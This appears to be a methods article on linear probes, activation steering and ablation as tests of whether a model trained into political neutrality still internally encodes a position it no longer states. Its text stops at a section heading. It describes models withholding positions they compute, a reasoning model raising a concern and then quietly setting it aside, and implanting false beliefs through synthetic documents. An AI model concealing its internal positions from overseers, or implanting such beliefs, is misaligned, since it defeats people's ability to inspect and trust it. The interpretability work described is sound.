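# Linear probes and activation steering as tests for a position a model has been trained not to state

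## What the two tools are meant to find out

A linear probe reads the numbers a language model computes on the way to its next word, and activation steering changes those numbers. Researchers use both to study what happens to a position (an answer, for or against, to a contested question) after training stops a model from stating it.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, prompted two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights Meta publishes, with the words "Abortion access in America should be". The version from before behavioural training continued with "a right, not a privilege" and a complaint that most counties lack a provider. The version from after that training called the topic complex and sensitive and summarised the arguments neutrally.

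Training could have done one of four things to the position in the model's first answer. It may have erased the position, so that nothing in the model's computation varies with it any more. It may have disconnected the position, so that the model still computes it but no later step turns it into words. It may have taught the model to withhold the position, so that later steps take it as an input and produce an answer that avoids it. Or it may have replaced the position with another, either the opposite one or the judgement that both sides have a case. If the model now judges that both sides have a case, it isn't hiding a position when it gives a balanced summary.

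Each of these has a similar documented case. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one class of picture and then tried to restore it. They recovered nothing when the forgetting method had reset whole layers. They call this deletion, and use "suppression" for content that the inner layers still encode. Here suppression means any training after which a model stops stating a position it used to state, whatever happened inside the model. Disconnection resembles a result in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, where Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that preference training stopped a model from producing toxic text, but that they could easily reactivate the internal vectors that promote it.

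Withholding is visible in a model that prints its reasoning. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, told DeepSeek-R1 to keep value considerations out of its reasoning. In 83 of 100 cases the model raised the concern in its reasoning anyway and then set it aside, and it never objected before complying. This behavior came from an instruction rather than training, so it only illustrates the pattern. On replacement, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 40,000 synthetic documents per false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. For most claims the model then used the falsehood in related tasks and defended it when challenged. These were factual claims, and contested questions may behave differently.

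### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and each layer adds an update to it. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write this as r(l+1) = r(l) + Δ(l), where r(l) is the vector that enters layer l and Δ(l) is the layer's update. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, written h from here on, and in Llama 3.1 8B it holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

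A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, so it continues a prompt as some document might. An instruction-tuned model is the same network after further training, usually on example answers and on human preferences between answers, to follow instructions and keep to norms such as political neutrality. This training changes the weights but normally not the number of layers or the length of the activation vectors, so a researcher can run the same text through both models and compare their activations directly.

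A base model has a position on a question only in the sense that its continuation supports one side, and that side can change from one question to the next. The base model that favoured abortion access in Tam's comparison also completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people".

Both tools assume that a position corresponds to a direction, a vector along which the activation moves as the answer goes from against to for. Saurez and colleagues give a reason to expect this in transformers. Much of the information passed between the parts of a transformer goes through linear maps, and a linear map can pick up the same information in many different contexts only if it lies along the same directions in all of them. But their own experiment shows that the assumption can fail. They trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on modular division. The model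 reached about 95% accuracy, while in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, because the model was using the information in a form that no linear probe could read.

### Reading a position: the linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier of the form

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Given activations with the labels "for" and "against", an optimiser picks w and b so that p comes out near 1 on the first group and near 0 on the second. The language model itself stays as it was.

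A cruder method, which needs no optimiser, gets a direction by subtracting the mean activation over the "against" examples from the mean over the "for" examples. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference of means as the weights of a probe for true and false statements.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two texts in favour give (3, 2) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 3). Two texts against give (1, 0) and (1, −2), with mean (1, −1). The difference of means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). We use v as w and set b = −2.3 so that the midpoint between the two means, (2.5, 1), gets p = 0.5. A new text has activation (4, 2). Its weighted sum is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, and adding b gives 1.7. Sigmoid(1.7) is about 0.85, so the probe classes the text as "for".

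With 4,096 numbers and a few hundred examples, an optimiser will nearly always find some w that separates the groups. The groups may also differ in subject or style as well as in position. The next two sections deal with these problems.

### Changing it: steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model generates text:

h → h + αv

The number α sets how hard the push is and which way it goes. The text against has activation (1, 0), and the probe gives it p = 0.15. With α = 5, the activation becomes (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, 4), and p rises to 0.96. That rise is not a finding, because adding v to h raises v·h in any model. The evidence from steering is in the text the model then produces. Tam saw the probe score shift by the same amount in the base and the instruction-tuned Llama, but only the base model's text became partisan.

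Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along v, by subtracting its projection:

h → h − (h·v)v

For the activation (4, 2), the projection is 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2), and subtracting it leaves (1.6, −1.2). The weighted sum is now zero, as it would be for every text after this operation, so the probe can no longer separate the two sides. It returns sigmoid(−2.3), about 0.09, for every text rather than 0.5, because zero along v is not halfway between the two groups. Ablation therefore removes the variation along v but may still leave the model closer to one side.

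Jalal-Kamali ran all three operations on a harmless behaviour: whether Llama 3.3 70B answers a mildly awkward request or asks a clarifying question first. A probe on the activation just before the first word of the reply predicted which it would do with 0.87 accuracy (chance is 0.5). Without steering, the model asked a question on 40% of the test prompts. Steering along the difference of means raised this to 86% in one direction and lowered it to 0% in the other. Ablating the direction cut the questions from 21 in 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while ablating a random direction left 19 and 23. This is roughly what success looks like, but the model showed this behaviour openly, which gave a baseline to check the results against that a suppressed position doesn't offer.

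### What each possibility predicts

To apply the tools to suppression, researchers take a set of contested questions, label each with the side the base model took, and record activations just before the model answers. A carried-over probe is fitted on the base model and applied unchanged to the instruction-tuned model. A retrained probe uses the same labels but is fitted from scratch on the instruction-tuned model's activations.

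Both tools are necessary because training can move a direction. Du and colleagues found that a truth probe fitted on base Llama 3.1 8B worked as well on the instruction-tuned version as that version's own probe (96% against 95% on statements about cities). The refusal direction transferred poorly. Ablating the instruction-tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while ablating the base model's direction cut them only to 95%.

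The table assumes probes that really do read position.

| What happened to the position | Carried-over probe | Retrained probe | Steering towards the old position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Chance | Chance | No return, unless the push itself supplies the position |
| Disconnected | Above chance, if the direction has not moved | Above chance | No effect, or a return if the push gets past the break |
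| Withheld | Above chance, if the direction has not moved | Above chance | No effect, or a return if the push outweighs the avoidance |
| Replaced | Below chance if the new answers are the opposite ones; near chance if they are balanced | Above chance for opposite answers; near chance for balanced ones | Must overcome the new position |

Erasure is harder to establish than its row in the table suggests. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a toy network that compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and reconstructs them, then trained it to stop reporting one feature. When they let the compression stage change during this training, a linear probe's score for that feature fell from 0.87 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, which the table would count as erasure. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still scored 0.72. The information it found was faint, since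 a little added noise brought this probe down to chance too. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on the feature, weakened it almost as much.

Steering has the reverse weakness, because it can appear to recover a position when little of it was left in the model. Jang and colleagues copied and amplified features from the original classifier inside one that had forgotten a class, and counted recovered accuracy as a sign that the class was still there. But a model that had never seen the forgotten class during its final training also "recovered", reaching more than 95% accuracy on pictures of birds. They attribute this to general features left over from pretraining, which is plausible. If so, the test can't distinguish a class the model learned and then lost from one it could always have built from those general features.

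Replacement by the opposite position should be the easiest to detect with the carried-over probe. A retrained probe can hide the reversal, because it scores well on fully reversed answers by flipping the sign of its weights. Slocum and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a truth probe on unrelated true and false statements. In models trained on the synthetic documents, the probe mostly classed the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. However, a persuasive system prompt inverted the probe's classifications in much the same way without any training, and models given such a prompt often dropped the claim once another model argued with them. If the replacement is a balanced answer, the accuracy of both probes falls towards chance, and the result looks like erasure.

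The two remaining cases, disconnection and withholding, have almost the same rows. In both, the activations carry the position, so both probes find it. Steering might have been expected to separate them, because a disconnected position would seem to have no route to the output. Suppose that moving the activation along v adds the same amount to every token's score. If two tokens' scores rise from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4, their probabilities stay at 0.73 and 0.27, so the text cannot change however far the activation moves. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can in this way leak nothing through its output while its last hidden state keeps any amount of information. Something similar happens in practice. After a Llama 2 model was trained to forget a news story, it gave the year of an event as 2004, while a small decoder trained on its layer 28 gave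 the correct year, 2005.

A null result from steering is equally consistent with disconnection and withholding, because a process that keeps a position out of the answer can continue to do so when steering strengthens that position. A positive result is also consistent with both. Strong steering at an early layer may reach the output by a route that ordinary activations never take, or it may overwhelm the process that withholds the position.

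Ablation may not distinguish a position that later layers use in order to avoid stating it from one that is disconnected from the rest of the model. Removing the position should change something only if later layers use it. But a model can write a balanced summary of the abortion debate from the subject alone, so it may write the same summary with the position removed, even if later layers had been using it. Finding out whether anything else in the model depends on the position requires testing what the model infers and does. The same tests are needed to determine whether the model endorses the position.

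## Training a probe to read a position and not a subject

Whether a political probe ends up reading position, or only subject, author or tone, depends on how researchers chose the texts and the labels.

### How researchers build a political probe

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) applied the whole procedure to 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, labeling each tweet with its author's party. Tam ran every tweet through the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activation at the last token in each of the 32 layers. Llama processes tokens from left to right, so only the activation at the last token can depend on the whole tweet.

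At each layer, Tam fitted a logistic regression (the sigmoid probe from the previous section) and scored it by five-fold cross-validation. Tam split the tweets into five parts, fitted the probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set.

The score is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three Republican tweets score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three Democratic ones score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1, the Republican tweet scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

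AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and rose little after that. Tam chose layer 18, where the direction was stable and enough layers remained for a steering push to affect the text. The probe's cross-validated AUC there was 0.935, compared with 0.715 for a plain difference of means. Tam takes this gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. It could also mean that tweets vary a lot along the line between the two means for reasons unrelated to party, such as length. Unlike a difference of means, a fitted probe can adjust its direction to reduce the effect of that variation.

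When Tam asked the model which party each tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the probe's AUC of 0.935, because many tweets carry no sign of party (such as one senator's annual Festivus greeting), and these lower accuracy much more than they lower AUC. Tam notes that the two numbers measure different things, but still concludes from them that the model encodes far more than it reports. Suppose 36% of the tweets on each side carry no sign of party and all get the same middling score, while the probe ranks the rest perfectly. AUC compares pairs of tweets, one from each side, and only a pair of two such tweets is a coin flip, so AUC is 1 − 0.36²/2, or about 0.935. For accuracy, each such tweet is a coin flip, which gives 1 − 0.36/2, or 82%.

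On these made-up numbers, the comparison is 82% against 64%. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the labels, because the probe learned from about 150,000 labelled tweets in each round of cross-validation, while the model had to answer from a bare prompt.

### Whose position the label records

A party label describes the person who wrote the tweet. The Festivus greeting is labelled Republican although it takes no position, and a Democrat's tweet against a Democratic bill would get the same label as a Democrat's tweet in favour of it. The procedure never tests what Llama's own answer would be. Tam acknowledges that the direction is whatever separates the two parties' tweets and may not match other notions of political leaning.

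In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) started from politicians' names instead of texts. They asked three chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for a statement by each of the 552 politicians associated with the 116th Congress, including the president. They began each answer with "In 2019, [name] said that" and recorded the activations at the end of that phrase. They labeled each politician with their DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from voting records and which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

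Because this label is a number and not a category, Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σ(y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

where y is the politician's score, x is the activation, and the second term penalises large weights. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer that move information between token positions. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. For each model, the best probe ranked politicians it had not been fitted on in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. With randomly shuffled scores the correlation was about 0.15.

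These prompts differ only in the name, so neither subject nor wording can explain the result, but memorisation might, since the scores are probably in the training data. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without refitting, to prompts in which the name of one of 400 news outlets was followed by "reported that". The readings correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of each outlet's slant by Ad Fontes Media, a company that has politically mixed panels rate articles. A memorised list of voting scores could not produce this correlation, so the transfer is good evidence for a general left–right direction. But the direction represents the positions of senators and news outlets, and a model can represent Fox News's position without sharing it.

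Models can represent more about other people's opinions than their outputs show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang compared models with the survey answers of 22 demographic groups. Answers read from the activations matched the human answers 52–66% better than the models' outputs did, and the researchers traced the loss to the final matrix, which turns the last vector into token scores. A probe that does better than the model's output is therefore not enough to show that the model is holding something back, because the same gap appears for information about what other people think.

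Labeling a model's own position requires asking the model. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, put the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test to seven instruction-tuned models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the surrounding prompt. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, but the answers also depended on the language. The 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse fell in the authoritarian right quadrant in Turkish, while its answers in other languages were spread over several quadrants. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to 0.5% of the questions in English and 29.3% in Russian. A label taken from one prompt in one language may therefore change with the wording or language, and a model that suppression has made neutral gives no answer to label. The base model's answers can be labeled instead, but those labels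 may also change with the wording or language.

### When the subject gives away the side

Suppose Democrats wrote 80 of 100 texts on voting rights and Republicans wrote the other 20, while Republicans wrote 80 of 100 texts on the IRS, the US tax authority, and Democrats wrote 20. A probe that recognises only the subject can call every voting-rights text Democratic and every IRS text Republican. It labels 160 of the 200 texts correctly, which gives an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.80. On a test set where each party wrote half the texts on each subject, its accuracy falls to 50%.

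Cross-validation doesn't detect this. A random fifth of the texts has the same skew as the other four fifths, so the probe scores 80% on texts it wasn't trained on.

Tam's breakdown of the partisan direction suggests that the problem is real. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rebuild each activation from a few active features, here at most 64 out of 32,768. Tam looked at the ten features that had the most weight in distinguishing the parties at layer 18. Five had recognisable political content. One responded to voting rights and democracy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Democratic. Another responded to attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its top 30 were all Republican. Tam describes these features as talking points, which seems right, but a talking point combines a subject with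 a position. If only one party tweets about voting rights in a particular way, we can't tell from the tweets whether the feature follows the subject or the position.

The steering results show that the direction does not carry subject alone. Tam pushed activations at layer 18 along the direction, by 15–30% of their length, on 150 prompts about contested issues. For the same prompt, "Medicare for All would", the leftward push produced praise for a fairer and more effective system, and the rightward push produced "a nightmare for taxpayers".

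Other completions fit better with a direction that carries a speaker's identity. For "Packing the Supreme Court would be", the leftward push led to "a 'grave threat' to democracy", in a quotation that the model made up and attributed to Barack Obama. The push therefore supplied a Democratic speaker but the position that Republicans usually take. The rightward push on the same prompt ended by defending a thirteen-seat court as constitutional. For "Repealing Obamacare would", both pushes led to text against repeal and changed only the authorities cited, from a Democratic senator to medical associations. Tam sorts the outputs into reversals of position, shifts of register and invented attributions, but does not say how many of the 150 prompts fell into each group.

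Ablation also had uneven effects. With the direction removed, "Bernie Sanders represents" led to a neutral biography, but the Medicare prompt still led to a conservative answer and the Obamacare prompt to a liberal one. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread across the weights, occupy more than one dimension, or re-emerge in later layers. Another possibility is that the direction encodes signs of who is speaking, so removing it leaves the position intact. Responses to prompts that don't mention policy also suggest this. Asked what the American Dream means today, the model brought up a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered left and an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* when steered right.

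### Author, style, negation and quotation

Subject is only one of the things that can correlate with position. Congress has 535 seats, so each member contributed a few hundred of Tam's tweets on average. A random split puts some of a member's tweets in the fitting data and others in the test data, so a probe can score well by recognising a home state or a favourite slogan. Keeping all of a member's tweets on one side of the split prevents this. Tam does not mention doing so. Kim and colleagues had only one prompt per politician, so no politician could appear on both sides.

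Style is a particular problem when testing for a suppressed position. A base model and its instruction-tuned version write differently whatever the question, so a probe fitted to both may learn to distinguish a blunt completion from a balanced summary. The section on political neutrality in Llama 3.1 describes a feature of that kind.

Negation reverses a position with a single word. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested how probes handle it, using harmful and safe claims about social groups instead of policy questions. They made two versions of each statement, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", and trained a probe without labels to give the two versions probabilities that sum to 1, with one of them close to 0. In one set of 1,250 statements, each harmful claim had a safe partner that differed only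 by the word "not". The word appeared in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so detecting it barely helped to tell them apart.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This would not have affected a probe that responded only to the presence of an extra word. In the larger models, the replacement changed the two measures of how consistently the probe treated opposite statements by 0.27 and 0.32. The measures differed by only 0.03 and 0.07 between pairs built by negation and sets that also included rephrased pairs. So the activations reflect what "not" does to a sentence, at least in some layers. Even in the larger models, only 28% of layers separated harmful from safe claims with at least 75% accuracy.

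A text can also describe a position without endorsing it. Kim and colleagues had models write essays on policy issues and ran their probes on every token. The probes gave a liberal reading for a passage containing the words "those who support immigration argue that it can bring many benefits". Kim and colleagues present this as a success, which it is if the goal is to track which perspective is being described. But an even-handed summary consists of such sentences, so a probe that finds a liberal position halfway through a neutral answer may only be detecting the liberal arguments presented there.

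### The position of a role

A probe might also pick up the position of a user who makes their politics clear, or of a part the model has been instructed to play. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, examined the second case with probes trained without political texts. They fitted a truth probe on pairs of uncontroversial statements drawn from Wikipedia, such as a film's correct genre and a wrong one, and a morality probe on pairs of everyday actions, such as calling in sick honestly and dishonestly. There was no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). On new uncontroversial examples, the truth probes were right 94–99% of the time and the morality probes about 99%.

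Then they applied the same probes to contested claims while a system prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. For actions that conservatives would defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona, depending on the type of probe, and 67–97% under the conservative one. Contested claims that liberals tend to believe scored lower under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, and their median probability of being true under the conservative persona was well below 50% for all the probes.

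This is the best evidence in these studies that a probe can read a position apart from the text that expresses it. The claims were identical under both personas, so subject, author, style and negation can't explain the change in readings. The prompt can't have pushed all readings one way either, because switching from the liberal persona to the conservative one lowered the readings for liberal claims and raised them for conservative ones. The readings therefore depended on both the claim and the persona.

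It also means that the reading belongs to whichever role the model is playing. With no system prompt, the probes classed most of the contested liberal claims as true or acceptable, which matched what the model wrote. This could equally be called the model's own position or that of the default assistant, a role that training established and a single sentence can replace. Either way, a probe result needs to come with the system prompt and whatever the user has revealed about themselves. Researchers can check for the user's influence by asking the model the same question after messages from users on opposite sides. If the reading changes to match the user's side, it isn't evidence of a settled position.

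### One direction or one per topic

So far this section has treated left and right as a single direction that applies to every subject, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four models to answer from the left or the right on one topic at a time, using six topics that included crime, immigration and science. For each topic they compared the left and right copies neuron by neuron, where a neuron is a single unit in the feed-forward part of a layer.

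Zhang and colleagues found that about 4.35% of neurons differed strongly between left and right for all six topics, and they call these general political neurons. Another 0.65%, which they call topic-specific, differed strongly for a given topic but not for all six. They then copied the activations of a right-trained model into the original model, which leaned left. Copying the general neurons' activations moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved its answers on the matching topic.

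Topics probably share more than the general neurons. When Zhang and colleagues froze these neurons and trained a model on one topic, the spillover onto other topics fell by only about 20% on average. Kim and colleagues' left–right steering shifted essays on all nine issues they tried, most reliably on immigration and abortion and less reliably on free speech and trust in science.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left–right axis mixes up largely unrelated positions. They fitted separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. By one of their methods, the direction for economic equality (a left position) and the direction for civil authority (a right position) had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, where 1 would mean the same direction. At layer 28 the similarity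 was −0.17. A probe fitted on economic texts at layer 8 would thus tend to class authoritarian texts as left-wing. But layer 8 may be a poor place to look for positions, since Hu and colleagues found that left and right texts almost overlap in the early layers. Their test on questionnaire items from other sources is more telling. A single left–right probe did well on texts like its training data but lost accuracy on these items, while the separate probes stayed accurate.

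### The crossed design

A better dataset breaks the link between position and everything else before anyone fits a probe. In a crossed design, every topic appears with both positions equally often, and the wording on the two sides matches as closely as possible. A small example with two topics:

| Topic | Left position | Right position |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | should be legal; should not be banned | should be banned; should not be legal |
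| Handguns | should be banned; should not be legal | should be legal; should not be banned |

A rule that uses only the topic gets half of these eight statements right. So does a rule that uses only the word "legal", "banned" or "not", because each word occurs equally often on both sides. The statements can separate the left's position from support for permitting things only because the left wants to permit one of the two things and restrict the other. If the topics were abortion and same-sex marriage, both of which the left wants to permit, a probe for permission would give the same results as a probe for the left's position.

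The next step is to fit the probe on some topics and test it on others that appear nowhere in the fitting data. With crossing alone, a probe could still memorise each side's catchphrases topic by topic, but catchphrases about handguns won't help it classify texts about trade unions. Each held-out topic also needs equal numbers of texts from both positions. Otherwise, a probe that represents trade unions as similar to some left-wing subject will label every text about them left-wing, and will score well if most of those texts are.

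Passing a held-out topic test is strong evidence that a probe detects something the topics share. A failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned subject matter, or the model may encode its position on the new topic separately, as the topic-specific neurons suggest. Fitting a second probe on the held-out topic alone, again with both positions and matched wording, helps to distinguish these explanations. If the second probe succeeds, the model encoded the position in a form the first probe could not detect.

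For data that already exist, such as Tam's tweets, an easier check is to compute AUC only from pairs of tweets on the same subject instead of random pairs. A probe that detects only subject gives both tweets in a pair the same score, so its AUC falls from 0.80 in the earlier example to 0.5. Author and style could still affect the result, but the check would show how much of the 0.935 comes from what the parties choose to tweet about.

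Hu and colleagues came closest to a crossed dataset. They took 970 news headlines on 17 topics and had GPT-4o write a left-wing and a right-wing statement about each one. Linear probes separated the two sides with average accuracies of 92–96% in eight models. Topic can't explain this, since both sides covered the same headlines, but vocabulary might. The instructions to GPT-4o defined each side by keywords such as "equality" and "market", so a probe that recognises talk of markets would do well. They also don't report keeping whole topics out of the training data. Kozlowski and colleagues used closely matched pairs and held out entire Wikipedia articles, but their fitting data contained no contested questions.

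Even a perfect crossed dataset of this kind only trains a probe to detect the position a text takes. To probe for the model's own position, researchers have to record the activation just before the model replies whether it agrees with a proposition, and use its reply as the label. Asking about each proposition and its opposite gives both replies within every topic. But if the model always agrees with left-wing propositions and disagrees with right-wing ones, a probe can score perfectly by detecting only whether the proposition is left-wing.

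Two methods can separate the model's position from the proposition's slant. One is to include questions on which the model departs from its usual side, as the base Llama did when it favoured abortion access and opposed Medicare for All. The other is to keep the propositions the same and use a persona to reverse the model's replies. If each topic has as many left-wing propositions as right-wing ones, and the model agrees with half of each and disagrees with the other half, a probe that reads only a proposition's slant or only its subject will score 50%.

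## Telling a real signal from an overfitted probe

Even with balanced topics and matched wording, a probe with more weights than training examples can memorise those examples and score perfectly on them, whether or not the model encodes a position.

### Why a probe can fit any labels

A probe on a d-dimensional activation h has d weights w and one constant b, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Suppose it must satisfy w·h + b = 1 for every text labelled "for" and w·h + b = −1 for every text labelled "against". Each text adds one equation. With d + 1 texts or fewer, there are at least as many unknowns as equations, and a solution exists for every set of labels, provided the activations are in general position. This condition rules out coincidences such as three points on one line, and activations of different texts nearly always meet it.

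For example, lines can produce all eight labellings of the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Setting w = (−2, −2) and b = 1 separates the first point from the other two, giving 1, −1 and −1. With a fourth point at (1, 1), lines can produce only 14 of the 16 labellings, because no line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1).

In 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee that a linear probe can fit any labelling covers up to 4,097 texts. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows that even with 8,194 texts, a probe can fit half of all labellings. Forty-eight prompts have 2⁴⁸ possible labellings, about 281 trillion, and a linear probe can fit every one of them.

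Tam's partisan probe doesn't have this problem, because it was fit to about 150,000 tweets with 4,097 parameters. But researchers who write their prompts by hand often have only a few dozen.

### Perfect scores on 48 prompts

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, showed the problem on models that avoid or distort answers about Chinese politics. The nine models were four versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Zhipu's GLM, one each from DeepSeek and OpenBMB, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as a Western comparison. Frank wrote 24 prompts on six topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the party, Hong Kong, and COVID) and paired each with a comparable question on a non-sensitive topic. The probe was a ridge classifier on the activation at the last token.

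In all nine models, at every layer Frank tried, the probe correctly classified all 48 prompts it was trained on. In Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the same kind of probe also separated food from technology, science from history, and geography from music with 100% accuracy, using 16 prompts for each pair. Frank then randomly shuffled the political labels 200 times, and the probe still reached 100% from layer 3 onward.

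In six-fold cross-validation, accuracy fell to about 50% on shuffled labels but was between 73% and 100% on the true labels across eight models. Frank also fitted the probe on five of the topics and their controls and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer of each model, it scored between 93.8% and 100%. Memorisation can't explain this, so the activations must contain something that the sensitive questions share.

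The label records only whether a question is sensitive, not the model's position on it. A probe that responds to anything about Chinese politics would therefore pass the held-out topic test. Frank's other results confirm that the probe's score is a poor guide to how a model answers. When Frank put sensitive questions to the models in Chinese, human raters classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as propaganda and none of GLM-4's, yet the probe scored 99.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and 94.8% on GLM-4. Frank draws much the same conclusion and uses ablation to study what the models do with the information the probe detects.

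### Shuffled labels, control tasks and selectivity

Frank's shuffling is an informal permutation test. In the full version, a researcher reruns the whole procedure on m sets of shuffled labels, counts the k runs that score at least as well as the real labels, and reports

p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

Jalal-Kamali ran a permutation test on the probe that predicted whether Llama 3.3 70B would ask a clarifying question. The probe had 8,192 weights and only 100 examples, so its training accuracy would not have been evidence of a real signal. From layer 16 onward, its cross-validated accuracy was higher than in all 200 runs with shuffled labels, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

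Shuffled labels don't reveal memorisation that carries over to new examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using activations from an early language model called ELMo. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can do well by remembering the usual label of each word. Hewitt and Liang therefore built a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. They define selectivity as

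selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task.

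The equivalent for Tam's tweets would be to assign every member of Congress a random party and use it for all of that member's tweets. If a probe could predict the random party for held-out tweets, some of the real probe's AUC of 0.935 might come from recognising authors.

A control can also preserve a known shortcut and measure what the real probe adds to it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would help a model reach the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe can partly succeed just by detecting how early a state comes. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position in the chain, which left that shortcut available. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases reported for the main layers, by an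 average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For political texts, the same design means shuffling labels only among texts on the same subject. In the earlier example, where one party wrote 80% of the texts on each subject, a control probe would still score 80%. A real probe that used only the subject would also score 80%, so its selectivity would be zero. Against fully shuffled labels, its selectivity would be 30 points. High selectivity therefore means that the model encodes the property only if the control keeps every shortcut the real probe could use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, goes too far when it draws this conclusion from high selectivity alone.

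Low selectivity can mislead as well. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts scored 74.5% on random word labels, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations identify the word they come from, so a good score on the control task may not reflect the probe's own capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random word labels are too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe that only memorises does best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe itself, so memorising random labels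 doesn't shorten the message.

Another useful control is to train the same kind of probe on a different model. Jalal-Kamali trained one on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the replies. This probe predicted the larger model's behaviour with 0.72 accuracy, because some prompts are visibly more ambiguous than others. A probe on the best layer of the 70B model reached 0.866, and only the margin of about 14 points can reflect anything particular to that model. Jalal-Kamali notes that some of this margin could also come from the larger model's better reading of the prompt.

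Similarly, in Frank's data, the probe scored 99.0% on both Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. So there is no difference in accuracy that could reflect the training that makes Qwen repeat the party's line.

### Choosing the penalty and the layer

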